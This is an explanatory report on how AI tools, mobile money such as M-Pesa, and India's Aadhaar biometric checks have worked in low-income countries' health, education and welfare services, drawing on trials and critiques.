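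Research elsewhere gives further reasons for caution. The World Bank describes a study in Nigeria in which a language model did not reliably catch missed diagnoses. Health workers found its feedback helpful but struggled to tell good advice from bad. In Rwanda, researchers tested whether a model could decide on referrals by listening to consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

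Good studies are also scarce. Sautmann and Weinert (2026), whose review the World Bank summarises, found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested tools for front-line care with real patients and staff in low-resource settings, and 17 of those measured a causal effect on health, quality of care or cost. All 57 tested tools that support a front-line health worker, because the reviewers looked only for those.

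### Teachers in Sierra Leone

In education, too, the studies mostly gave AI to people who already do the job. The World Bank reports that teachers in Sierra Leone who tried an AI assistant on WhatsApp preferred it to ordinary web searches. They found its answers more accurate and relevant, and it used less mobile data, which matters where teachers pay for the data. These findings don't show whether the assistant helped children learn. A 2024 study in Sierra Leone also found that teachers needed guidance and support before they were comfortable with AI tools, even on a messaging app they already knew.

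Six studies measured learning from AI tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States, and the World Bank reports an average gain of 0.12 standard deviations from about 30 sessions. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and the Bank equates it to at least half a year of schooling. Individual estimates ranged from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.55, with a mathematics tutor in Ghana producing a gain of 0.36. The Bank warns that the average may be too high because it rests on a small set of pilot studies.

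The World Bank concludes from those studies that AI tutoring works best alongside teachers. In Brazil, researchers gave teachers software that marked students' essays. The teachers used the time they saved to discuss structure and argument with the class, and students did better in the college entrance examination. A school without teachers could use the same software to mark essays, but it would have nobody to lead those discussions.

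A child with an AI tutor on a phone may well learn more than a child with neither a tutor nor a teacher, so a village that can't attract a teacher has good reason to try one. But the most successful programmes that the World Bank reviewed kept teachers actively engaged, so their results may not carry over to such a village.

### Where AI takes over a specialist's job

In some services, AI takes the place of a scarce professional. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and screening normally requires a specialist to examine a photograph of the eye. In Rwanda, patients' adherence to referrals was 30.1 percent higher when software graded the photographs than when a human graded them after a delay. This is leapfrogging in a fairly strong sense, because Rwanda did not have to train the specialists first, though it still needed a clinic to take the photograph and a hospital to treat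 the patient.

The value of AI software for tuberculosis screening can depend on whether clinics already take X-rays. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, where they did, a government assessment found that an AI system read chest X-rays more accurately than radiologists and at lower cost. In Nigeria, health workers took portable AI-assisted X-ray machines to temporary screening camps. Compared with asking people about their symptoms, this found only eight more cases and cost considerably more. The World Bank concludes that, on cost alone, such software makes most sense where clinics already use X-rays to screen for the disease.

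The Bank makes the same point about front-line AI in general. Reliable electricity, an affordable connection and a working device can matter more to whether a tool lasts than how advanced its model is. Success at one step can also overload the next, for example if screening finds more patients than hospitals can treat. The AI is only one part of the service a ministry has to fund, and often the cheapest.

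There is a good argument for improving the chain where it already exists. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions in existing clinics could prevent some of these deaths, and AI Consult and Horizon 1000 offer that kind of help. The other 40 percent occur among people who, like the family in the drought district, never reached the health system, and we can learn very little about them from trials in staffed clinics.

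A few studies test AI that deals with the public directly. ConsiliumBots, a Chilean service, gives students personal advice on college applications, and the World Bank credits it with helping 44 percent more students go to college. Evidence from Mexico suggests that a chatbot that guides people through cognitive behavioural therapy exercises can improve their mental health at low cost. These results are encouraging, but neither service had to decide what anyone was entitled to. Togo's Novissi programme is a closer test because it did make such decisions, but it was a temporary emergency scheme, and its evaluators measured how well the models identified poor people.

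Even when AI only gives information, it may work least well where people have no office to ask instead. For the *World Development Report 2026*, researchers asked four leading language models about 20 public services in 166 countries. The models did better on countries whose governments scored well on a United Nations index of digital services. They also did better on countries where English is the main official language, even after the researchers adjusted for income. A chatbot has to learn about a service from what a government has written down, and a state that has never run a drought payment has written very little about how to appeal one.

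## What did mobile money skip, and what did it still depend on?

Togo sent its Novissi payments by mobile money, which lets people keep money in an account on their phone and send it by text message. The best-known version is Kenya's M-Pesa, which the phone company Safaricom launched in March 2007. M-Pesa deserves much of its reputation as a model of leapfrogging.

### How a transfer works

Kenyans were sending money by phone before M-Pesa existed. Most bought their airtime in advance and could pass it to another phone at little or no cost. Someone in Nairobi would buy airtime and send it to a relative, who sold it to a neighbour for cash, perhaps at a small discount. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) explains that M-Pesa turned this trade into a commercial service.

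Suppose a farmer's son working in Nairobi wants to send his mother 1,000 shillings. Fees aside, he gives 1,000 shillings in notes to an agent, usually a shop or petrol station that earns commission from Safaricom. The agent keeps the notes and moves 1,000 shillings of electronic money, which it bought in advance, from its own M-Pesa account to his. He types in his mother's phone number and the amount, and Safaricom's computers subtract 1,000 from his balance and add 1,000 to hers. She walks to an agent near her home, sends that agent 1,000 shillings of electronic money, and receives 1,000 shillings in notes.

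No banknotes travelled between Nairobi and the village, and the total amount of electronic money stayed the same. When an agent buys electronic money, the payment goes into a trust account that the phone company holds at one of a few commercial banks. Together, the trust accounts should hold as many shillings as all the phone accounts.

The transfer leaves the Nairobi agent with extra cash and less electronic money to sell, while the village agent has plenty of electronic money but is running low on cash. Both have to exchange one for the other, often at a bank. Suri and Jack cite this as one reason customers gained from having several agents nearby, since any one of them might be out of cash.

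### The branch, and everything else

Kenya skipped the bank branch. Branches cost a lot to run and reached few people outside Nairobi and the larger towns, and the country had only about 1,000 cash machines when M-Pesa began. Opening a bank account could take weeks, while opening an M-Pesa account took minutes. Mobile money had less of an advantage where banks already served most people. In South Africa, the phone companies Vodacom and MTN closed their mobile money services, citing high costs and the large number of people with bank accounts.

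M-Pesa still depended on existing institutions. Customers register with an identity document, normally the national identity card, so the state had to issue those cards first. Commercial banks hold the money. Those same banks lobbied the central bank to restrict M-Pesa and regulate it as a bank, and M-Pesa grew quickly partly because the central bank did not do so. A regulator that yielded more easily to pressure might have stopped it in its first years.

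M-Pesa also benefited from being run by a dominant phone company, Safaricom, because sender and recipient were usually both its customers already. British aid helped pay for M-Pesa's development through a project that began in 2000 and gave a million pounds to Vodafone, later Safaricom's largest shareholder. By 2018 the Kenyan state owned 35 percent of Safaricom, which accounted for about 40 percent of the value of the Nairobi stock exchange.

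M-Pesa depended above all on its human agents. Kenya had about 110,000 of them by 2014, roughly forty for every cash machine. Suri and Jack call them "human ATMs" and credit the agent network as much as the technology for M-Pesa's spread.

Agents are just as important today. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) gives 2025 figures from the GSMA, the phone operators' trade body. Mobile money had 2.3 billion registered accounts, 593 million of them active in a given month, and handled $2.1 trillion over the year. About 11 million agents were active each month, and their number has grown faster than the number of active accounts every year since 2021. Cash deposits and withdrawals still made up 37 percent of the value of all transactions.

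Poor countries could afford so many agents because customers' fees pay the agents' commissions, so no government has to put them on a payroll. That arrangement would work badly for a benefits office, because a clerk who earned a commission on every approved drought claim would have an incentive to approve false ones.

M-Pesa did not make banks unnecessary either. In 2010 the central bank allowed banks to serve customers through shops, as M-Pesa did. In 2011 a Kenyan bank and M-Pesa launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that customers open on their phones without visiting a branch. More than 10 million people had one by April 2015. Suri and Jack also found that households that gained more M-Pesa agents nearby were more likely to have a bank account by 2014.

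### Did M-Pesa reduce poverty?

The most famous claim about M-Pesa, from Suri and Jack's 2016 study in *Science*, is that it lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2 percent of the total, out of poverty.

They could not simply compare M-Pesa users with non-users, because users tended to be richer and better educated. Instead they counted how many agents had set up within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010. They argue that the location of new agents in those years was close to accidental, because Safaricom had more applications than it could handle and, outside Nairobi, knew little about where the applicants were. As a check, they used an earlier rural survey and found that food consumption in 2007 did not predict which places would later gain more agents.

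They surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned several times, ending in 2014. By then they had dropped Nairobi because too many households there had moved away, and had lost 35 percent of the households elsewhere, leaving about 1,600.

For each extra agent nearby, consumption per person in 2014 was about 1.2 percent higher, and 3.1 percent higher in households headed by women. Each extra agent also cut the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day by 0.7 percentage points. Households had gained 4.7 agents on average, which implies a fall of about 3.3 points. Suri and Jack applied that fall to the country's households, leaving out Nairobi, the far north and another 17 percent to allow for households they had lost track of. They estimated that 194,000 households had moved above the $1.25 line.

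But the average effect vanished in a second test in the same paper, when Suri and Jack measured the change in consumption since 2008 instead of its level in 2014. The effect remained positive for households headed by women and was slightly negative for those headed by men. M-Pesa was already more than a year old in 2008, so this test may miss some early gains. Gubbins (2017), in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, suggests the result may instead reflect better-off households headed by men sending money to poorer ones headed by women. That would still be a real benefit, but a different one from making the country richer. Gubbins also points out that 64.5 percent of the original households lived in towns, more than double the national share, which makes any national total unreliable.

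A harsher critique came in 2019 from Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* They make six objections:

- Many of the small businesses that women started would have failed.
- The businesses that survived would have taken customers from their neighbours.
- M-Pesa has made it easy to fall into debt.
- Much of Safaricom's profit leaves Kenya.
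- Fast transfers help mainly people with relatives who have money to send.
- The study had no proper control group, and agents may simply have followed wealth.

The first objection weakens the finding only somewhat, because the study measured what households consumed in 2014, by which time many of the failures would already have happened. The last objection is partly mistaken, because Suri and Jack did have a comparison group, the 55 percent of households that saw no increase in nearby agents, and they tested whether agents had followed wealth. Gubbins found one sign that agents might have done so, a link between the growth in agents and the use of bank accounts in 2008.

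The objections about neighbours and debt are harder to answer. The study compared households within the same area, so if one trader gained by taking another's customers, the comparison would count the gain and could exaggerate it. A family that eats better on borrowed money also looks the same in a consumption survey as one that eats better on its earnings. Bateman and colleagues also suggest that the research may have served its funders' interests, but offer no direct evidence. Suri and Jack do not appear to have published a reply.

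Randomised trials elsewhere had mixed results. In rural Uganda, researchers placed agents at random and found limited effects on the average household, although families who received money from relatives saved on travel, according to VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households*. In Bangladesh, researchers trained poor families with a migrant relative to use mobile money. Those families received more money, consumed more and were less often poor. In Mozambique, Batista and Vicente (2025) found in *Is mobile money changing rural Africa?* that more people left the villages that got mobile money and farming there declined, but households that stayed were better off, especially after floods.

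The most consistent evidence is that mobile money helps households get through bad times. In earlier work, Suri and Jack found that a shock such as a crop failure or a lost job cut consumption by 7 percent in households without access to M-Pesa, but not in households with access. Those with access received more money, from more people, who lived further away. This is probably the best reason to want mobile money in a drought district, whether or not the government makes drought payments. The 2 percent figure is much less certain.

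### When the phones stop

Families who rely on transfers from relatives to get through a drought need the mobile money service to work. On 28 October 2026, M-Pesa stopped working properly. The problem reportedly began at about two in the morning and affected the whole country, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Safaricom confirmed a fault but did not immediately explain its cause or say how many customers it affected or when the service would return.

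M-Pesa handled 46.4 billion transactions worth 41.7 trillion shillings in the year to March 2026, or about 127 million transactions a day (Wakoba, 2026, *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases*). Its dominance helped it spread, but also meant that a fault in one company's system became a national problem.

Anyone with banknotes could still have bought breakfast that morning. Cash needs no network and no central record of who owns what, and everybody knows how to use it. It is an unusually good fallback that no one had to plan, because Kenyans use notes alongside their phones all the time. But it only helps people who already have some, because an agent with a full till can't safely pay out to a customer whose balance nobody can check.

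In Sudan, many people had no cash when the network failed. The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), had been at war since April 2023. Banks had closed or were struggling, looters had taken people's belongings, and much of the country's trade had moved to phone payments. Many people used Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's app. Unlike M-Pesa, Bankak is a bank's own service, but neither works without a connection.

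The RSF held most of the capital, Khartoum, including the phone companies' headquarters. Industry sources told Reuters that the RSF began shutting down the networks on 5 February 2024 and finished two days later (*Sudanese left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout*, 2024). They said RSF soldiers had threatened to do this unless engineers restored service in Darfur, a western region under RSF control. An RSF source denied that the group was involved. Clingendael's *Internet Lifeline Sudan* (2024) estimates that almost 30 million people lost internet and telephone service for several weeks.

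Nasir's *Communication blackout* describes a Khartoum resident, Amani, who supported a large family on money that relatives abroad sent through a banking app. When the transfers stopped, the family turned to a volunteer-run communal kitchen. But the kitchens received their donations through the same kind of app, and a kitchen that fed 850 families a day closed because it could not access its money. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several systems at once, including those meant to back each other up.

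Volunteers in two parts of greater Khartoum closed their kitchens, which affected more than 50,000 families, according to Sudan Tribune's *Internet outage halts food aid, leading to deaths in Khartoum* (2024). One of the groups reported that people had died as a result. In a city at war, it is hard to tell which deaths the blackout caused. But aid workers told Amnesty International, for *Sudan* (2024), that some people could not withdraw money that had already reached their accounts, so for them the blackout itself was the obstacle.

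Cash could not replace phone payments because there was so little of it. "There's no cash in the country," a resident of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, says in Reuters' *Sudanese seek connections through Starlink after weeks of blackouts* (2024). The blackout probably made the shortage worse, since everyone who had paid by phone now needed notes at once. Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* attributes a severe cash crisis to the outages. More notes might not have been enough. One volunteer told Nasir that Khartoum's merchants also relied on mobile banking and had run short of goods to sell.

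People found ways around the blackout, but most were expensive or dangerous. Some travelled to neighbouring states to collect cash. Others paid for Starlink satellite internet, at about $2.50 an hour in Omdurman and $5 in Khartoum coffee shops where RSF soldiers supplied the equipment. They needed cash to get online and reach the money in their accounts, and one volunteer feared that soldiers would force customers to open Bankak and transfer their savings. In mid-March, most of the capital still had no mobile coverage.

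Few countries will lose their phone networks to a militia, but Sudan's dependence on phones grew in a way that could happen elsewhere. Banks became harder to use, phone payments kept working, and people held less cash. Everyday use keeps a fallback such as cash working without deliberate upkeep, but people have less reason to use it as the digital service becomes more successful. Mobile money payments to shops grew by 42 percent worldwide in 2025.

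### What arithmetic can check

Every step of the son's transfer to his mother is addition or subtraction, so each instruction has a right result that everyone involved can agree on. An auditor can compare the total in the phone accounts with the total in the trust accounts. The son knows how much he sent and the mother can see how much arrived, so if 100 shillings go missing, at least one of them is likely to complain. After a breakdown, engineers can restart from the last correct balances and work forward. People can still defraud the system, and Safaricom dismissed 118 employees in fraud cases in the year to March 2026.

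A drought payment ends with a mobile money transfer, but first a person or an AI has to decide whether the family lost enough of its crop to qualify. Arithmetic can't settle that. If the AI mistakenly paid every family in the wrong village, the ministry's accounts would still balance and wouldn't reveal the error.

Handing out cash also requires a decision about who should get it. A shopkeeper can accept a banknote without knowing anything about the customer, but a mobile money agent distributing notes in the drought district would need someone else to say which farmers should receive them.

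M-Pesa has since taken on some of these harder decisions. M-Shwari decides who can borrow, and how much, from a customer's record of mobile money and airtime use, similar to the data Togo's models used to estimate poverty. The bank finds out that M-Shwari has lent too much when a customer fails to repay, but it never finds out when M-Shwari turns away someone who would have repaid, because there is no loan to track.

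## What happened when India required biometric identification for welfare?

A family wrongly refused its rice ration can go hungry, whereas a borrower wrongly refused an M-Shwari loan can usually manage without it. Over the past fifteen years or so, India has required an electronic identity check for much of its welfare system, and researchers have counted many of the people who failed it. The check is far simpler than the decision about the drought payment, because the machine checks only whether the person at the counter is who they claim to be, not whether their family is poor or has lost its crop.

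The check usually depends on Aadhaar, a 12-digit number that the Indian government issues to residents. The government collects each person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph so that nobody can enrol twice, as Khera (2019) explains in *Aadhaar Failures*. India began issuing the numbers in 2010 and had issued almost 1.3 billion by the time *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reviewed a decade of research on their use. For 8 percent of people, Aadhaar was their first identity document.

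Enrolling gives a person an identification number but does not entitle them to benefits. Someone must also link the number to a record that does, such as a ration card or a pension account. Indian officials call this linking "seeding".

### Six steps to a bag of rice

India's Public Distribution System provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. A poor household with a ration card can buy five kilos per person each month. Dealers used to look at the card and write the sale in a ledger. Where the biometric check is compulsory, the customer puts a finger on a reader, the dealer's machine usually sends the scan to a central server, and the sale goes ahead if the server finds a match.

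Biometric identification at a ration shop requires electricity, a network connection, a working fingerprint reader, a legible fingerprint, a correct response from the server, and a correct link between the Aadhaar number and the ration card. Nazar Khalid, who studied ration shops in the eastern state of Jharkhand, calls several of these technologies "undependable" in RICE Institute's *Aadhaar, biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand*.

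If each of the six parts worked 98 percent of the time and they failed independently, all six would work at once about 89 percent of the time, and the customer would fail about one time in nine. When Jharkhand began to require the check, about 23 percent of beneficiaries had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card. Replacing one of the 98 percent rates with 77 percent lowers the overall success rate to about 70 percent.

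People who fail the biometric check can try again. In a Rajasthan survey that Muralidharan and colleagues summarise, fewer than a quarter of beneficiaries passed on the first attempt, but about 96 percent passed within four. Among those who left the shop without rations because the check had failed, 70 percent had to come back the next day.

Trying again works for a dropped connection, but not for fingertips worn smooth by manual work or a number that a clerk typed wrongly, so people with these problems fail month after month. If the one-in-nine failures were random, a family would miss a ration about once every nine months. If half the failures came from permanent faults, five or six families in every hundred would get nothing all year, though the average failure rate would be the same.

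Some people never reach the fingerprint reader. The Quint describes several whom researchers met in rural Jharkhand in 2017. Olasi could not walk to the enrolment booth. Chander could not get an Aadhaar number because he had no other proof of identity. Asha Devi Gozu lost her pension over a typing error in her Aadhaar card. Face recognition would help people with worn fingertips, but it would not have helped any of these three.

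Even when every step works, the biometric check stops only some kinds of theft. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish identity fraud, such as a dealer collecting grain in the name of somebody who has died or never existed, from quantity fraud, such as a dealer taking a customer's fingerprint for twenty kilos and handing over eighteen. The check can stop the first but not the second, and it doesn't correct the list of who counts as poor. The researchers argue that a government should find out which kind of fraud it has before it buys any machines.

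There was a good deal of identity fraud in India's cooking gas subsidy. The economist Prabhat Barnwal found that households' purchases fell by 11 to 14 percent when the government began paying the subsidy into Aadhaar-linked bank accounts. Purchases recovered when the government unexpectedly ended the scheme, and the black-market price of gas then fell, which suggests that subsidised cylinders were being diverted again. Barnwal could not rule out that genuine households accounted for some of the drop in purchases.

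### Andhra Pradesh pays people either way

The first of two large randomised trials took place in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh, before India had built Aadhaar into its main welfare programmes. The state issued its own biometric smartcards. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied the smartcards' effect on two programmes. One guarantees every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other pays small monthly pensions to elderly people, widows and disabled people.

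The work programme offered many chances to steal. A local official called a field assistant recorded who had worked. Many workers, especially those who could not read, also let the field assistant keep their passbooks and collect their wages from the post office. In one illustration, a worker earns 100 rupees, and the field assistant reports 150, hands over 90 and keeps 60. A field assistant could also claim wages in the name of a villager who had not worked and did not know about the claim.

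Under the new system, the state paid through banks, which used local agents, preferably women from the village. A worker put her card into the agent's machine and pressed a finger on the reader, and the machine compared the print with the one on the card without needing a remote server. Once 40 percent of a village's beneficiaries had enrolled, the agent took over payments for everybody, including people without cards, who signed or left a thumbprint on a paper roster. The agent could also pay cardholders when the reader broke or their fingerprints did not match. A rule that lets a person complete a transaction the machine has rejected is called a manual override.

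A lottery decided which subdistricts got the cards first. Across eight districts with some 19 million rural people, the researchers compared 112 subdistricts that got the cards early with 45 that waited about two years longer. In 2012 they surveyed more than 8,000 households and matched their answers to the official payment records. By then only about half of the payments in the first group went to people with cards, so the trial measured the effects of a half-finished reform.

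With biometric identification, workers collected their wages 6 to 10 days sooner than in the other subdistricts, where the average wait was 34 days, and spent 22 fewer minutes on each collection. Households earned 24 percent more from the programme while the government spent no more on it, so the extra money must have come from what officials had been taking. The researchers estimate that leakage, the share of the money that never reached its intended recipients, fell from about 31 percent to 18 percent. The size of the fall is uncertain because many households held more than one job card, which the researchers had to adjust for. The time workers saved was worth about $4.5 million, slightly more than the $4 million the system cost for the work programme.

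Muralidharan and colleagues also looked for groups that the reform had harmed and found none. More households got work than before. Of the workers who had used or enrolled for the cards, 90 percent preferred them to the old system, although 60 percent worried that the card reader would not work when they went to collect their payments.

About 11 percent of the households sampled from the work programme's lists did not exist or had moved away, and the cards did not measurably reduce that share. Payments in those names probably continued, because the override let people collect without a fingerprint. Andhra Pradesh accepted some inclusion errors (payments to people who were not entitled) to avoid refusing people who were.

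### Jharkhand requires a fingerprint

Jharkhand made the opposite choice for food rations, requiring customers from 2016 to authenticate with Aadhaar on machines in its ration shops. Within six months, more than 90 percent of the planned shops had the machines. The same researchers again used a lottery, with 87 subdistricts getting the machines early and 45 getting them later. Their sample represented 15.1 million people, they write in a 2020 exchange with critics (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*).

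The biometric check alone did not reduce leakage, which stayed at about 20 percent both with and without it. The average household received as much food as before. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number received about 10 percent less, and customers made more wasted trips to the shop.

These results agree with an earlier, smaller study. In June 2017 a team that included the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera surveyed 890 households in 32 villages and called the reform "pain without gain". Drèze, Khera and Somanchi point out in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that at most 3 percent of ration cards were fake, so the machines addressed a problem that Jharkhand hardly had. Dealers mostly stole by giving people less than their full ration, which people there call *katauti*. Khera told The Wire that most households her team asked reported receiving the same amount before and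 after the machines arrived.

Scroll.in reported a much worse figure, Drèze's calculation from government data that cardholders in Ranchi district received only 49 percent of their entitlement after the check became compulsory. That calculation had no comparison group, so the trial is a better guide to the average effect across the state. But an average can hide a lot of harm to the roughly one-fifth of beneficiaries who had not linked a number.

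Another reason the check alone could not reduce leakage was that the state still sent each dealer enough grain for every card on the shop's list, so the dealer kept whatever customers failed to collect. In July 2017 Jharkhand began what officials call reconciliation, subtracting from each new delivery the grain that, according to the machines, the dealer should still have in stock. If a dealer received 100 kilos and recorded sales of 70, only 70 would arrive the following month.

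The state applied the rule to all the months since the machines had arrived. On paper, the average dealer in the early areas held more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, roughly a month's supply. Many dealers had already sold it or let it spoil, so when the state cut their deliveries, they had little to give out. In the first month, 1.6 million more people in those areas, about 13 percent of beneficiaries, received nothing. Dealers and customers complained, and the state dropped the policy after four months, then brought it back in August 2018.

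Both sides agree that this hurt people but disagree about what it achieved. Muralidharan and colleagues calculate that 66 percent of the first month's cut in deliveries came out of leakage and 34 percent out of what households received, and that the split was about even over all four months. They estimate that if the state had ignored the old stocks and started each dealer at zero, leakage would still have fallen, though by less, without significant harm to customers. Drèze and colleagues reply that the state merely recovered some grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and that leakage in the fourth month was above its previous trend. They regard the estimate about starting at zero as speculation.

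The first month's data show that dealers lost grain they would otherwise have kept. Dealers also expected less from the trade, and in areas with early machines they thought the future bribe for a shop licence would be 72 percent lower. But four months of a policy that the state was already relaxing can't show whether leakage would have stayed down. The harm to beneficiaries is clearer, as the journal version of the study, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

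| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages for public works, and pensions | Subsidised grain |
| Comparison | 112 subdistricts with smartcards, 45 without | 87 subdistricts with early machines, 45 with later ones |
| Identity check | Fingerprint against the person's own card | Fingerprint against Aadhaar, mostly online |
| Pace | About half of payments after two years | Machines in over 90 percent of shops within six months |
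| If the check failed | Agent paid by hand | Code by text message, for people with a registered phone |
| Leakage without the reform | About 31 percent of wages | About 20 percent of grain |
| Leakage with the reform | About 18 percent of wages | No change from the check alone, then a short-lived fall when the state cut deliveries |
| Effect on recipients | 24 percent more earnings from public works | 10 percent less food for unlinked households, then wider losses |

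### How much did the override matter?

Muralidharan and colleagues at first considered Andhra Pradesh's unauthenticated payments a loophole. After seeing the results, they suspected that these payments were an important reason why nobody seemed to have lost out. In Jharkhand, by contrast, overrides were "de facto not available", they wrote in their reply to Drèze and colleagues.

Neither trial tested the override by itself. Every village that switched in Andhra Pradesh had one, and shops in Jharkhand in practice did not, so the evidence comes from comparing two states that also differed in other ways. The closest thing to a direct test comes from within Andhra Pradesh, where people without cards in villages that had switched got their money as promptly and with as little trouble as people with cards. This evidence is weaker than the main results because enrollment was not decided by lottery,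 but it is what one would expect if the override worked.

The override can explain why Andhra Pradesh avoided losses, but not why it made gains. Leakage there fell only among people who had biometric cards. In the subdistricts without them, about a quarter of job cards with official payments belonged to real households that reported receiving nothing. A fingerprint check is well suited to stopping that kind of theft, because the field assistant can no longer collect the money alone. Jharkhand's dealers mostly gave customers who came in person less than they were owed, which a fingerprint check doesn't prevent. A generous override would probably have spared unlinked households their 10 percent loss, but would have left leakage unchanged.

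Permission to serve people without a fingerprint would have helped even less in July 2017, when many customers went without because the shop had no grain.

It also matters who can override a failed fingerprint check. In Andhra Pradesh, the state paid banks and their contractors a 2 percent commission on payments in villages that had switched, so they earned money when people got paid. The agent who handed over the cash was not the field assistant who reported the work. In Jharkhand, before reconciliation, a dealer who refused a customer could keep the customer's grain. Letting dealers record sales without a fingerprint would have allowed honest ones to serve widows with worn fingertips, but it would also have allowed dishonest ones to record sales that never took place. Someone other than the dealer would have needed to approve each override, or at least check it afterwards.

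The two sides disagree about what explains the rest of the difference. Drèze and colleagues think that the technology mattered and that an offline smartcard would suit rural Jharkhand better than a system that depends on a distant server. Muralidharan and colleagues found no significant difference between Jharkhand's online and offline shops. They also don't think weak administration was the main problem, because Jharkhand ranked 17th out of 19 states on a governance index but rolled out its machines much faster than Andhra Pradesh, which ranked third. They point instead to the two governments' goals. In their view, Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service, so the money saved went to workers, while Jharkhand was following a national policy of saving public money.

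Speed was part of that difference. Andhra Pradesh spent four years working out its procedures in other districts before the trial began, and did not make the cards compulsory during the rollout. Jharkhand made its check compulsory while almost a quarter of beneficiaries had no linked number. That share later fell below 2 percent, so a trial today would probably find fewer people shut out. But the people who remain unlinked may be the hardest to reach.

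Andhra Pradesh's override consisted of a paper roster of who should be paid, a woman in the village with cash in hand, and a rule that allowed her to pay without the machine. The state had the roster because it had run the programmes on paper for years. Without an office, the drought district could still hire an agent fairly quickly, but its only list of recipients would be the one inside the AI system.

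### Cancelled cards

Jharkhand also removed people from the lists. On 27 March 2017 the state's most senior civil servant announced that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. On 22 September the government listed cancelling "fake ration cards" as one of its achievements. At different times that year it gave totals ranging from 300,000 to more than 1.1 million, and Drèze and colleagues say it has never released the list of cancelled cards.

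The Wire reported that the researchers who ran the trial checked a sample of the cancelled cards and found that close to 88 percent belonged to genuine households. Some of those households may not have been poor enough to qualify, but Drèze and colleagues think there were few of these, since most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible. Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families. Nobody told the families that the state had cancelled their cards, or why.

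Pensions followed a similar pattern. In October 2016 the administration of Khunti district stopped paying pensions to people who had not linked their Aadhaar number, according to The Quint. The state later said that Aadhaar had helped it remove 300,000 "fake" pensioners. But according to The Wire's *Is Jharkhand Really Showing the Aadhaar Way to Success in New India*, figures that seven districts released under India's freedom of information law showed that only 7 percent of the pensioners they had removed could be called fraudulent.

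Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in Jharkhand, died on 28 September 2017, six days after the state listed its cancelled ration cards as an achievement. Drèze and colleagues say that she died after prolonged hunger and that the state had cancelled her family's ration card. Her death made national news, and newspapers reported other starvation deaths in households that had lost their rations because they could not link an Aadhaar number.

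The cause of any one of these deaths is hard to prove, because very poor families often have several things going wrong at once, and a badly nourished child can die of an illness that a healthier child would survive. The evidence that the state cut off genuine households is much stronger than the evidence about how many people died as a result. Even so, a family that depends on the ration has little else to eat when it stops, and the state did not know which of the families it was cutting off depended on it.

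According to Muralidharan and colleagues, many officials thought that activists who opposed Aadhaar on principle were exaggerating a few bad cases. The officials had some reason to be wary of complaints. In Andhra Pradesh, local officials who could no longer steal as easily had passed on misleading stories of broken machines and inconvenienced pensioners, and in 2013 the state's leaders nearly scrapped the smartcards in response. The trial's results helped persuade them not to. In Jharkhand, however, the complaints that officials dismissed were accurate. Settling the matter took a household survey in both states, because payment and delivery records could not show who had gone without benefits.

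Muralidharan and colleagues propose stricter rules for removing people from the welfare rolls. A government would have to visit the household and have a record of at least twelve consecutive months in which nobody used the card. They also suggest that customers who always use the same shop could verify their identity with the central server once a year and authenticate offline the rest of the time. This would still catch cards whose owners had died, and eleven of every twelve collections would not need a network connection.

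### The 2018 judgment and the exemptions

India's Supreme Court ruled on the dispute over Aadhaar in 2018. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, the court let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and other transfers of public resources, and for income tax. It made an exception for children receiving benefits, and it barred private companies from requiring Aadhaar for services such as bank accounts. The judges also recognised that a compulsory check could exclude people entitled to benefits, and said fallback arrangements would be important.

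The ruling did not slow the spread of Aadhaar. Muralidharan and colleagues counted 183 central government schemes that used it in some way, and 301 uses by state governments. In a national survey published in 2019, 3.3 percent of people said they had been denied a bank account because of problems with Aadhaar, and 0.5 percent of children had been unable to enrol in school for the same reason. The ruling made such refusals illegal, though some may have happened before it.

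The exemptions vary a good deal in how easy they are to use. India's public childcare and nutrition centres are supposed to help people without an Aadhaar number get one, and to accept other proof of identity in the meantime. Backups that depend on a phone fail many of the same people as the main system. Jharkhand's ration shops offered a one-time code by text message, but few customers had a working phone whose number was correctly linked to their Aadhaar record. Muralidharan and colleagues also mention a poor widow in Bihar who lost her Aadhaar card and could not recover the number, because most ways of doing so required a registered phone or email address.

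National surveys suggest that such failures affect a small share of people, and that other obstacles affect more. In the 2019 survey, 1.5 percent of people reported losing food rations because of problems with Aadhaar, compared with 3.2 percent for other reasons. For the public works programme, the figures were 1 percent and 31 percent. Two thirds of the people Aadhaar had shut out of a service still said they were satisfied with Aadhaar. But an exclusion rate of 2 percent would affect more than 20 million people in India, and homeless people were among the most likely to be excluded. The surveys also relied on people's own accounts of why they were refused, and people may not know the reason.

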